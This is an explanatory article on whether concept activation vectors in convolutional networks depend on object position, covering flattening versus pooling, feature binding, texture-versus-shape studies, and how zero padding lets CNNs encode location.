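# Spatial dependence of concepts in convolutional networks: when a concept detector depends on where the object is

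## What is a concept vector, and how can location enter it?

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by passing it through a series of layers, each of which turns its input into a set of numbers called activations. A concept vector is a direction in the space of a layer's activations that represents something a person would recognise, such as "striped" or "wheel". Researchers use concept vectors to find out what a trained network represents and whether, for instance, stripes make it more likely to classify an image as a zebra. The vectors are usually labelled with a single word that doesn't specify a location, so a vector labelled "striped" could represent stripes anywhere in the image or only in some part of it.

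*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a "striped" vector trained on images with stripes only on the left still responds when the stripes are on the right. The experiment used Elements, a synthetic dataset in which every image holds four shapes of varying colour and texture. It compared vectors trained on left stripes with vectors trained on right stripes, measuring how strongly each kind responded to both sorts of image. The responses to left and right stripes separated clearly. The network in this test had learned some classes that depend on place, such as "striped triangles on the left", so its training rewarded position information. The result therefore shows that a concept vector can depend on place, but not how often ordinary ones do.

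### Convolutional layers and shifts

An image enters the network as a grid of pixels. A convolutional layer has a number of filters, each a small block of weights, often three by three in height and width. The layer slides each filter over the grid and computes a weighted sum of the values under it at each position. A simple non-linear function usually follows, most often one that sets negative values to zero. Each filter keeps the same weights at every position, so one that detects vertical edges in the top left corner also detects them in the bottom right.

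The outputs of one filter form a grid called a channel. Together, the channels make up the activation array $a$, which has height $H$, width $W$ and $D$ channels. The value of channel $d$ at row $h$ and column $w$ is $a_{h,w,d}$. Each location in the array has a receptive field, the region of the input image that can influence it. This region is three pixels wide after one three-by-three convolution, five after two and seven after three.

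Most networks also shrink the grid at some layers. A max-pooling layer, for example, may keep only the largest value in each two-by-two block, and a strided convolution moves its filter two or more steps at a time. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) explains that both enlarge the receptive field with less computation than bigger filters would need. If a two-by-two pooling layer comes before the third convolution in the example above, the receptive field after that convolution is ten pixels wide instead of seven.

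Two properties describe what happens when the image moves. Let $T$ be a shift of the image by some number of pixels and $F$ the part of the network under study. $F$ is translation equivariant if shifting the input shifts the output by a corresponding amount:

$$F(T x) = T F(x)$$

It is translation invariant if shifting the input leaves the output unchanged:

$$F(T x) = F(x)$$

A convolution that moves one pixel at a time is equivariant except at the edges of the frame. Downsampling breaks this equivariance. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives a one-dimensional example with the signal (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1). Max-pooling over successive pairs turns it into (0, 1, 0, 1). Shifting the signal by one step changes the pairs, so max-pooling returns (1, 1, 1, 1), which is not a shifted copy of the first output. Equivariance may still hold for some shifts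 (here, those by an even number of steps), and Zhang calls this periodic equivariance.

A convolutional layer's filters work the same everywhere, but the layer is equivariant, so its output preserves location. When the stripes move from left to right, the high activations in the "stripe" channels move with them, and the whole array shows where the stripes are. Whether a concept vector uses that information depends on how the researcher trains it.

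### Training a concept vector

The standard recipe comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, who named the result a concept activation vector, or CAV. The researcher first assembles a probe dataset: positive images that show the concept (photographs of striped objects, say) and negative images, usually a random selection. These images need not come from the network's own training set, and Kim and colleagues found that 30 pictures per concept sometimes sufficed. The researcher runs every image through the network up to a chosen layer, records the activations, and fits a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier consists of a vector of weights $v$ and a constant $b$, such that

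$$a \cdot v + b > 0$$

for images with the concept and not for the others. Geometrically, the classifier draws a flat boundary between the two clouds of activations, and $v$ points at right angles to it, towards the concept's side. That $v$ is the concept vector. The separation is rarely perfect on new images; Nicolson and colleagues put the typical accuracy at 80 to 95%.

According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), the original code by default uses a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) instead average the activations of the concept images, subtract the average over all the probe images, and scale the difference to length one. They report that this is 46 times faster on average and gives vectors of similar quality. The method is simple enough to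 carry out by hand, which will be useful below.

Neither procedure refers to the concept itself. The classifier is trained only on the two sets of images, so any regular difference between them can end up in the vector. appliedAI TransferLab's short summary of the method, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, gives the example of a vector for "male" that instead represents a person in a suit because the user chose the counterexamples carelessly. The object's position in the frame can be another such difference. Even with the positive images fixed, drawing new random negatives produces a somewhat different vector, so *α-TCAV* (2026) treats the concept vector as a random variable.

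### From the vector to the TCAV score

A vector that separates striped from other images shows that the information is present in the layer. It does not show that the network uses it. To test for use, Kim and colleagues nudge the activations a little way along the vector and observe the effect on the output. Let $h_k$ be the remainder of the network, from the chosen layer to its output for class $k$ before conversion into a probability. The sensitivity of class $k$ to the concept, for one image $x$ with activations $a$, is the directional derivative

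$$S_k(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(a + \epsilon v) - h_k(a)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(a) \cdot v$$

where the gradient $\nabla h_k(a)$ lists how fast the output changes with each activation. A positive value means that a small step towards "striped" raises the output for, say, "zebra".

The TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors") score is the share of the class's images for which this derivative is positive. If a step along the "striped" vector raises the zebra output in 80 out of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8. The score depends only on the derivative's sign, not its size.

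If only linear operations lie between the chosen layer and the output, the gradient is the same for every image, and so is the derivative. The score for a single vector must then be exactly 0 or 1. For this reason, Nicolson and colleagues leave out the last convolutional layer of their networks.

Any two sets of images yield a vector, even two random sets, and a meaningless vector still has a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, each time against a fresh batch of random images. They then run a two-sided t-test of whether the scores differ from 0.5, with a correction for testing more than one hypothesis. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras but did not pass the test. Nicolson and colleagues compare concept vectors with random vectors more directly. They train 30 vectors per concept with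 the same positive images and different negatives, and train further vectors to separate one random set from another. They then test whether the two groups have the same mean score, at a threshold of p < 0.01. The mean score of the random vectors, often very close to 0.5, is the baseline.

These tests protect against noise, but not against a vector that responds reliably to the wrong thing. A vector for "stripes on the left" can pass them as easily as a vector for stripes in general.

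### Flattening and pooling

The classifier takes a list of numbers as input, but the convolutional layer outputs a three-dimensional array. Kim and colleagues say in a footnote that the researcher flattens the array, placing all its values in one long list. Location enters the concept vector at this step, because the flattened vector has a separate weight $v_{h,w,d}$ for every channel at every location. In ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, the array after the last convolutional layer measures 7 by 7 by 2,048, which flattens to the 100,352 numbers cited by Schmalwasser and colleagues. (The two blocks before it have arrays of the same shape, so the same count applies to layers where the TCAV score is informative.) A channel that responds to stripes contributes 49 entries to the list, and the classifier receives no information that these entries belong together. If someone shuffled the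 list in the same way for all images, the classifier would learn the same weights in the shuffled order.

There are also far more weights than training images, so many different sets of weights fit the same images. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained vectors for 148 concepts on a late layer of ResNet50, using 50 positive and 50 negative images for each, and every classifier sorted all its training images correctly. When so many solutions fit, a chance pattern in how a small probe dataset's images are composed, such as striped objects that happen to sit low in the frame, can influence the vector.

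The alternative is to add up each channel over all locations before training:

$$s_d = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{w=1}^{W} a_{h,w,d}$$

This is pooling again, though over the whole grid at once and outside the network, as a step in preparing data for the classifier. In ResNet50 it leaves 2,048 numbers, and the pooled vector has one weight $v_d$ for each of them and no index for place. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues show that this amounts to a flattened vector under a constraint. If every location must share the same weight for a given channel, the weight moves outside the sum over locations:

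$$\sum_{h,w,d} v_d \, a_{h,w,d} = \sum_{d} v_d \, s_d$$

Averaging instead of adding only divides every value by 49, and scaling the vector to length one removes that factor. Taking each channel's maximum gives a different vector, which also has no separate weights for different locations. To compute a TCAV score, the researcher copies the 2,048 weights to all 49 locations and proceeds as before.

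Both forms have been used in published work. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) learned one weight per filter and applied the same weights at every grid location to mark which pixels of an image belong to a concept. Their output was a map, so it still showed where the concept was. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tries pooling over locations, by maximum or mean, before computing a concept vector.

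A made-up layer with two locations, left and right, and a single channel that responds to stripes shows the difference between flattened and pooled vectors. An image with stripes on the left has activations (1, 0), one with stripes on the right has (0, 1), and one without stripes has (0, 0). Suppose a flattened vector is trained by the averaging method on positives with stripes on the left and an equal number of negatives without stripes. The positives average (1, 0), all the images together average (0.5, 0), and the difference, scaled to length one, is (1, 0). If half the positives have stripes on the right instead, the same steps give (0.71, 0.71). The pooled vector is a single weight of 1 wherever the stripes are in the positives.

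| Image | Activations (left, right) | Response of flattened vector, positives on the left only | Response of flattened vector, positives on both sides | Response of pooled vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes on the left | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Stripes on the right | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |
| No stripes | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first flattened vector does not distinguish stripes on the right from no stripes. The second responds equally to stripes on either side. A flattened vector can therefore depend on location, but whether it does depends on the probe dataset. Pooling sums both striped images to 1, so no choice of weight or constant could let the pooled vector separate them.

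The difference also affects the TCAV score. Suppose the output for some class is the left activation, so the class is effectively "stripes on the left". The gradient is then (1, 0) for every image. A flattened vector trained on left stripes has a derivative of 1 and a score of 1, while one trained on right stripes, (0, 1), has a derivative of 0 and a score of 0. The pooled vector, copied to both locations, has a positive derivative and a score of 1, which correctly indicates that stripes matter to the class but not that only the left ones do.

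However, the pooled vector cannot distinguish the two locations only if the channel responds to stripes in the same way at both. If we add a second channel that responds only to stripes on the left, the pooled activations become (1, 1) for left stripes and (1, 0) for right stripes, and a pooled vector with nonzero weight on the second channel separates them. Pooling removes the place index from the weights, but any position information that the channels themselves carry remains in the sum.

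## Does recognising objects require detectors tied to particular places?

How much the place index in a flattened vector matters depends partly on what the network had to learn in training. If a network could recognise a striped triangle only by using separate detectors for the left and right of the frame, we should expect spatially dependent concept vectors almost everywhere. Nicolson and colleagues come close to this view when they describe Elements. They argue that because each image holds several objects, the network has to learn "object/location-based" representations of the concepts rather than image-wide ones. Having several objects in an image does mean that the network needs object-based representations, but it doesn't follow that those representations must be tied to location.

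### Image-wide, object-bound and position-specific representations

An image-wide representation records how much of a feature the image contains, such as the total amount of stripes. An object-bound representation records which features occur together on one object, wherever that object is. A position-specific representation changes with the object's place in the frame.

Psychologists have long studied the difference between image-wide and object-bound representations, and they call the task of working out which features belong together the binding problem. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define a feature code $F$, which lists the features present anywhere in the scene, and an object code $O$, which lists the combinations of features present. The object code determines the feature code, but not the other way round. For example, a red square, a blue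 circle and a red circle give the feature code "red, blue, square, circle", and adding a blue square would change the object code but not the feature code.

If $Z$ is the network's representation of the scene, its binding information is the mutual information $I(O;Z)$, the number of bits by which knowing $Z$ reduces the uncertainty about $O$. Some of those bits may come from knowing the features alone, so Huang and colleagues also define a version that subtracts them:

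$$I(O;Z \mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z)$$

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) similarly distinguishes concept-level recognition (which colours and shapes are present) from object-level recognition (which colour goes with which shape).

Neither definition involves position in the frame unless someone includes it. Huang and colleagues allow "top-left" as a feature, and one of their examples of an object is a "top-left occluded triangle". Such features make the object code position-specific too. Whether recognising objects requires position therefore depends on whether the classes are defined by it.

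### Two images with the same totals

A made-up example shows how a network can bind features without using position. Image A has a striped triangle and a solid square, and image B has a solid triangle and a striped square. Suppose the layer has two locations, left and right, with one object at each. It also has two channels, one for stripes and one for triangles. Each channel is 1 where its feature is present and 0 elsewhere.

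Both images contain one striped object and one triangle, so the totals are (1, 1) for each, and no function of the totals can separate A from B. In Huang and colleagues' terms, if A and B are equally common, there is one bit to learn about the object code, and the totals contain none of it.

Now add a third channel that computes, at each location,

$$c_{h,w} = \max(0,\ a_{h,w,\text{stripes}} + a_{h,w,\text{triangle}} - 1)$$

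A one-by-one convolutional filter with two weights of 1 and a constant of −1, followed by the usual non-linear step, outputs 1 only where stripes and a triangle coincide.

| Image | Left (stripes, triangle) | Right (stripes, triangle) | Totals | Conjunction (left, right) | Sum of conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| A, objects swapped | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
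| B | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| B, objects swapped | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The sum is 1 for both versions of A and 0 for both versions of B. The filter and the sum each use the same weights at both locations. The resulting object-bound representation does not encode position.

Separate weights for each location wouldn't have solved the problem without the conjunction. Summing the stripe and triangle activations over the two versions of A gives an array in which every entry is 1, and the same is true for B. A linear classifier on the flattened array therefore has the same average response to A as to B, whatever its weights, so it cannot separate both versions of A from both versions of B. A concept vector for "striped triangle" can therefore work only in a layer where the network has already combined the two features, whether the activations are flattened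 or pooled.

The class "striped triangle on the left" is different because the conjunction sums to 1 for both versions of A, but only one of them belongs to the class. To separate them, the classifier must either give the conjunction a larger weight at the left location than at the right or use a channel that already distinguishes left from right.

A network could also build an object-bound detector from position-specific ones, by learning to detect striped triangles at each position and adding up the results. But this would be a strange approach in a convolutional network, since every filter already applies to the whole grid.

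Researchers now build test images on the same principle as A and B. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) uses scenes with one small target among 10 to 50 distractors, some of which match its colour and some its shape. For 9,366 pairs of images, the test swaps the target's colour, shape or both with another object's. This changes the correct answer but keeps the objects' positions and the overall counts of colours and shapes the same, so a model that only counts features can't tell the two images apart.

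Huang and colleagues measured where pretrained vision transformers keep binding information. These networks divide an image into patches and hold one set of activations (a token) for each patch, plus one that summarises the whole image. In scenes with several objects, the summary token encoded less than half of the binding information, while the patch tokens together encoded nearly all of it. Transformers are not convolutional networks, but the result illustrates a general risk that reducing a grid to a single summary can lose combinations the network has not yet made explicit.

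### What the Elements dataset requires

Images in the standard version of Elements are 256 by 256 pixels and contain four objects, each between 48 and 80 pixels in size. An object has one of six colours (red, green, blue, yellow, cyan, magenta), one of five shapes (square, circle, triangle, plus, cross) and one of three textures (spots, diagonal stripes, solid). Brightness and the texture's alignment with the object's edge also vary. There is a class for every combination of two or three concepts, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", giving 153 classes (63 pairs and 90 triples). Each object belongs to four classes, so an image can belong to as many as 16.

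Nicolson and colleagues are right that image-wide features are not enough here. If shapes and textures are independent and equally likely, about 47% of images contain both stripes and a triangle, but only 24% contain a striped triangle. A network that reported a striped triangle whenever it detected both features would be wrong about 23% of all images. Their network reached a validation accuracy of 99.98%. If this figure counts every class label separately, always answering "no" would score about 90%, because most classes are absent from most images. Even so, an error rate of 0.02% is far too low for a network making errors on the scale of 23%, so theirs must have bound textures to shapes.

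Did it also need to know where the objects were? Its architecture suggests not. After six convolutional layers, it averages each channel over the whole grid and passes the averages to one fully connected layer. The output for class $k$ is

$$y_k = b_k + \sum_{d} w_{k,d} \, \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{h,w} a_{h,w,d}$$

The network therefore reached its accuracy with an output layer that, like a pooled concept vector, has no index for place.

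One solution would be to give each of the 90 full combinations its own channel, active only where that combination occurs. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) calls such codes conjunctive and explains that they avoid the binding problem because two objects that share a feature no longer share a representation. The class "striped triangles" is then the sum of six channels, one per colour. The standard network has 128 channels in its last convolutional layer, so 90 would fit. The receptive fields are probably large enough too. With three-by-three filters and two-by-two pooling after each of the first three layers, they would be 70 pixels wide in the last convolutional layer, about the size of one object. The task therefore does not rule out this solution, though the trained network may well do something messier.

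On a more charitable reading, "location-based" means that the computation is local, because the network has to check for stripes and a triangle at the same location to find a striped triangle. This requirement is the same everywhere in the frame, so it gives no reason to expect a concept vector that responds more strongly to objects on the left. As with pooled vectors, the channels may still carry position information of their own. In the separate version of Elements that has left and right classes, the network does need position information to tell the classes apart.

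### How far image-wide statistics go on natural images

Elements forces a network to bind features because its designers mixed the features at random. Features occur together much more regularly in photographs. Stripes and a horse's outline usually belong to the same animal, so a network that detects both somewhere in the image can often guess "zebra" without checking that they are in the same place.

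Before deep learning, many image classifiers counted how often each of a vocabulary of small image patterns occurred, ignored where the patterns were, and classified the image from the counts. The best of these bag-of-features models reached a top-5 accuracy of about 75% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes (top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct class is among the model's five best guesses). Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how accurately a modern network could classify images under the same restriction. They replaced most of ResNet-50's three-by-three filters with one-by-one filters, which limited the final receptive field to 9, 17 or 33 pixels across in images of 224 by 224 pixels. The resulting networks, called BagNets, compute the evidence for each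 class from every small patch and average it over the image.

BagNets reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches. The lower figure is about the same as that of AlexNet, which started the deep learning boom in 2012. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%, so most of the performance is possible without using information about how the patches are arranged. The BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera. A picture of five unconnected wheels would count as better evidence for a bicycle than a normal picture of a bicycle.

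A BagNet can combine any features within a 33-pixel patch, so it does not quite reduce an image to totals of separate features. A patch that shows a striped corner, for example, might be enough to bind stripes to a triangle. But a BagNet can't relate one patch to another. Like the Elements network, it averages over locations and has a single set of output weights, though its receptive fields are smaller.

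Ordinary networks may not work the same way as a restricted network, so Brendel and Bethge tested VGG-16, an older convolutional network. They scrambled images with an algorithm that roughly preserves local statistics. Top-5 accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise. Brendel and Bethge also masked patches singly and together to see whether the effects added up, as they would in a BagNet. In VGG-16, parts of the image more than 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. Deeper networks showed more interaction, and the scrambling algorithm does not work on ResNets at all, so the case for a bag-of-features strategy is weaker for the networks researchers usually study with concept vectors.

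In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and showed them to networks and people. The full study included 97 participants, who saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

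Texture here means a pattern whose statistics are the same across a region, which makes it a natural candidate for an image-wide representation. The preference for texture is not built into the architecture, because a ResNet-50 can learn to rely on larger structures when the training images require it. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape over the texture 81% of the time. BagNets did badly on the repainted images, and the version with nine-pixel patches reached a top-5 accuracy of 10.0%, compared with 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet.

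### What later work found

Recent studies have cast doubt on the size of the texture preference. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the cat with elephant skin is not a fair test. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the image, and it included colour and bits of outline. Human participants answered by clicking on icons showing the categories' shapes.

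They instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut 800 images into a three-by-three or six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, or smoothed away fine texture while keeping the edges. The numbers below are percentages of each observer's accuracy on the original images.

| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
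| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. The three-by-three shuffle also tests dependence on position, because it moves pieces about 75 pixels wide to random places in the frame. The standard ResNet-50 keeps 83% of its accuracy, and it should have lost much more if its detectors worked only in particular places. The test is lenient, since most of the images were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and there were only 16 broad categories. The sharp drop for the six-by-six shuffle is harder to interpret. Its pieces are about 37 pixels wide, larger than the patches on which BagNets do well, but BagNets are trained to use only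 small patches, and shuffling also adds artificial edges that are absent from an ordinary network's training images.

The results also vary by type of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on satellite and aerial images, smoothing the texture hurt performance much more than it did for everyday photographs. Fields and residential areas look like textures from above, so image-wide statistics may be enough more often for these images.

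Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the mixed images were hard to recognise. When convolutional networks could choose from all their classes, they named the shape correctly in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. A preference score doesn't show this, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They built a new benchmark of 6,000 images with separate shape and texture cues that both people and networks can recognise. ResNet-50's texture preference score was 0.49 on these images, which is roughly no preference, compared with 0.77 on the older ones. The strong claim that these networks rely mostly on texture therefore no longer looks right, but the BagNet accuracies are still evidence of how much networks can recognise from local features.

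Local features fail most clearly on a test that resembles images A and B on a larger scale. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. Any total over the pieces is the same for both arrangements. A model scores only if it recognises both images of a pair, and with nine categories, it would succeed by guessing just over 1% of the time.

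On the anagram test, BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. A vision transformer trained on image captions (SigLIP) scored 77.8%, while a similar transformer trained on class labels scored 23.6% despite slightly higher ImageNet accuracy. High ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor indicator of whether a network relates the parts of an object to each other. A preference for shape over texture is not enough for a high anagram score either, since training on repainted images raised that preference but had little or no effect on the score.

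DINOv2, a transformer, scored 61.1%, but its score collapsed when Doshi and colleagues let each patch in the middle layers exchange information only with its nearest neighbours. Recognising the anagrams therefore required comparing parts of the image that were far apart. These comparisons depend on where the parts are relative to each other, not where they are in the frame. If the whole wolf moves to the right, its ears are still above its muzzle, and a filter with a large enough receptive field can detect that arrangement with the same weights at every location.

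## Where does a convolutional network's position information come from?

A network can recognise most objects without recording where they are in the frame, but its activations usually contain that information. One reason is equivariance, which means that an object's activations move across the array when the object moves. If the array is then flattened into a vector, those activations can be multiplied by different weights depending on their position. The channel values themselves can also depend on where the object is.

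When an object moves, pooling cancels the shift in where its activations occur, but not any change in their values. A filter's output can depend on position even though its weights are the same everywhere, and the explanation starts at the border of the image.

### How zero padding marks the border

A three-by-three filter centred on an edge pixel extends beyond the image, where there are no values to multiply. Most convolutional networks fill the gap with zeros (zero padding), which keeps the output grid the same size as the input.

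Consider a made-up row of seven identical pixels and three layers that each add every value to its two neighbours:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| After layer 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| After layer 3 | 13 | 22 | 26 | 27 | 26 | 22 | 13 |

The image is uniform, so all the variation comes from the padding. The outermost values are low after the first layer because one of the three numbers in each sum is a padding zero. The next layer adds these low values to their neighbours, so the padding's effect spreads inward by one location per layer. After three layers, only the middle value is the same as it would be in an endless row.

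These values show the distance to the nearest edge, but not which edge it is. A filter with unequal weights can identify the edge. For example, a filter that subtracts the left neighbour from each value outputs 1 at the left end of the original row and 0 everywhere else.

Even when an image is entirely black, its border usually becomes detectable in the second layer. The black pixels match the zero padding in the first layer, but each filter adds a constant, so its outputs are usually not zero and differ from the padding around them in the next layer.

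Downsampling makes the mark spread faster. After three halvings of the grid, neighbouring locations are eight pixels apart in the image, so each further three-by-three layer carries the mark another eight pixels inward. Padding can affect a location only if that location's receptive field extends past the edge of the image. In the standard Elements network, receptive fields in the last convolutional layer are about 70 pixels wide, so zero padding would mark only about the outer 35 pixels of a 256-pixel image. In most modern networks the receptive field is larger than the image, so the mark can reach every location.

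### How the border changes the response to an object

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) show in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* that the border can also delete part of the response to an object. In the two-location layer from earlier, stripes on the left give (1, 0) and stripes on the right give (0, 1). Suppose a filter in the next layer gives each location the value from the location to its right. Stripes on the right then give (1, 0), because the left location copies from the right one. Stripes on the left give (0, 0), because their value would move left, off the grid. The sums over both locations are 1 and 0, so this channel responds to stripes only when they are on the right, even though its weights are the same at both locations.

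In practice, one convolutional layer is enough to extract position information. Kayhan and van Gemert trained a network with a single five-by-five filter, followed by a maximum over the whole grid, to detect whether an image patch was in the top left or bottom right corner, and it was right every time.

They also measured how far from the border a network can still detect position. They placed photographs 56 pixels wide in the top left or bottom right of a black square, surrounded the square with a black margin of up to 512 pixels, and trained networks to tell the two positions apart. Networks with random, frozen filters succeeded only fairly near the border. Frozen filters from ImageNet training worked at greater distances, so ordinary training on object classes extends the reach of the position signal. Training the whole network on the position task extended it furthest. A ResNet-18 still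 succeeded 128 pixels from the border, which is farther than any pixel in a standard 224-pixel image can be from the border (112 pixels). A BagNet with 33-pixel receptive fields failed far from the border, as the mechanism predicts.

A network may also use position when the task is about something else. In another experiment, Kayhan and van Gemert trained networks on images of a red and a green block on a black background. The class depended only on which block was on the left, but in the training images the blocks were always near the top for one class and near the bottom for the other. They then tested the networks on new images with the same heights and on images with the heights swapped. The table also gives the number of times a filter three pixels wide covers the outermost pixel of a row. The filter covers an interior pixel three times.

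| Border handling | Times the filter covers the outermost pixel | Accuracy, same heights (%) | Accuracy, heights swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 1 | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary zero padding | 2 | 99.8 | 8.4 |
| Circular padding (values from the opposite edge) | 3 | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| Wider zero padding (full convolution) | 3 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

An accuracy of 0.2% means the network had learned to use height rather than the order of the colours. The shortcut disappeared when the filter covered every pixel equally often. A concept vector can pick up the same kind of shortcut if the striped objects in its probe dataset happen to sit low in the frame.

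### Reading position from trained networks

These experiments rewarded networks for using position, or at least let them benefit from it. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, instead looked for position in networks trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. They froze each network, resized the activations from five of its blocks to a common grid, and trained one three-by-three convolution to turn them into a fixed map, such as one whose values rise steadily from left to right. This convolution has the same weights everywhere and no padding, so it can produce such a map only if the channel values differ between left and right. Activations merely moving across the array would not be enough.

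The score was the rank correlation between the output and the map, where 1 is a perfect match. On photographs, the convolution scored 0.01 when applied directly to pixels, 0.74 with activations from VGG16 and 0.93 with activations from ResNet-152. On plain white images, it scored 0.87 and 0.99 with the same two networks, so the signal does not depend on what the picture shows. Even a one-by-one filter, which uses the channel values at a single location, scored 0.54 with VGG16.

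The score also rose with depth. The first block of VGG16 alone gave 0.10, the fourth 0.61 and the fifth 0.66, which is consistent with each layer carrying the border mark further inward. Later blocks have more channels, which may explain part of the rise, but not the rise from the fourth block to the fifth, since those two have the same number.

To test whether padding was the source, Islam and colleagues removed it from VGG16, and the score fell from 0.74 to 0.38. But the filters had learned to work with padding, so some of the drop may come from disturbing the activations in other ways. In a follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues trained a separate five-layer network for each kind of padding. Zero padding gave 0.41, circular padding 0.30, repeating the edge pixels 0.22, mirroring the image 0.21 and no padding 0.20. They conclude that a lack of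 padding precludes position encoding, which is too strong, since the unpadded network still scored 0.20, and 0.43 for a map that peaks in the middle of the frame. Some of this may come from the photographs, since people tend to put the subject in the centre.

The result still seems to contradict Kayhan and van Gemert, who found that networks without padding exploit position the most, but the two groups measure different things. Without padding or downsampling, each value in the array depends only on the contents of its receptive field, by the same rule everywhere. A uniform image therefore gives a uniform array, with no mark of the border from which a readout could recover position. But the filters still cover an object at the edge fewer times than one in the middle, so the total response after pooling can change with the object's position.

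Wider zero padding has roughly the opposite effect. It equalises how often the filters cover each pixel but also surrounds the image with more zeros. When Islam, Jia and Bruce added padding to the convolution that worked directly on pixels, the score rose to 0.27 with one ring of zeros and 0.40 with two. Kayhan and van Gemert placed their coloured blocks on a black background, which blends into the padding, so the zeros did little to mark the border in their test.

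How much position information a network keeps also depends on its training task. VGG16 scored 0.98 after training to label every pixel by category, compared with 0.74 after training to classify whole images. A pixel's height in the frame helps to distinguish sky from water, for instance, so training on pixel labels is more likely to preserve position information.

### Position after pooling

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021, *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*) showed that a network's channels can retain position information even after the network averages each one over all spatial positions. They pasted small photographs into one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a ResNet-18 to identify which cell held the photograph, using only the averaged channels. They also trained a comparison version that randomly shuffled the averaged channels before the final layer. Both versions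 were trained to name the object as well.

| Grid | Cell by guessing (%) | Cell, channels in order (%) | Cell, channels shuffled (%) | Object, channels in order (%) | Object, channels shuffled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 11.1 | 100 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 73.6 |
| 5 × 5 | 4.0 | 100 | 37.8 | 82.4 | 72.2 |
| 7 × 7 | 2.0 | 100 | 21.4 | 82.1 | 69.9 |

Shuffling the channels lowered accuracy much more on the larger grids, so the network had evidently learned to mark position by which channels were active. The shuffled version still did far better than guessing, which means some position information survives in the set of values regardless of their order. Mirrored and repeated edges also gave 100% accuracy, so a network can learn position without zeros at the border if training rewards doing so strongly enough.

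The networks in the table had learned to output location, but Islam and colleagues could also decode the cell from a frozen ResNet-18 trained only on ImageNet classes, by applying a one-by-one convolution and then averaging over the grid. Because both steps are linear, this is the same as fitting a linear classifier to the averaged channels, which is how researchers train a pooled concept vector. An ordinary image classifier can therefore have a pooled vector for "in the top left cell".

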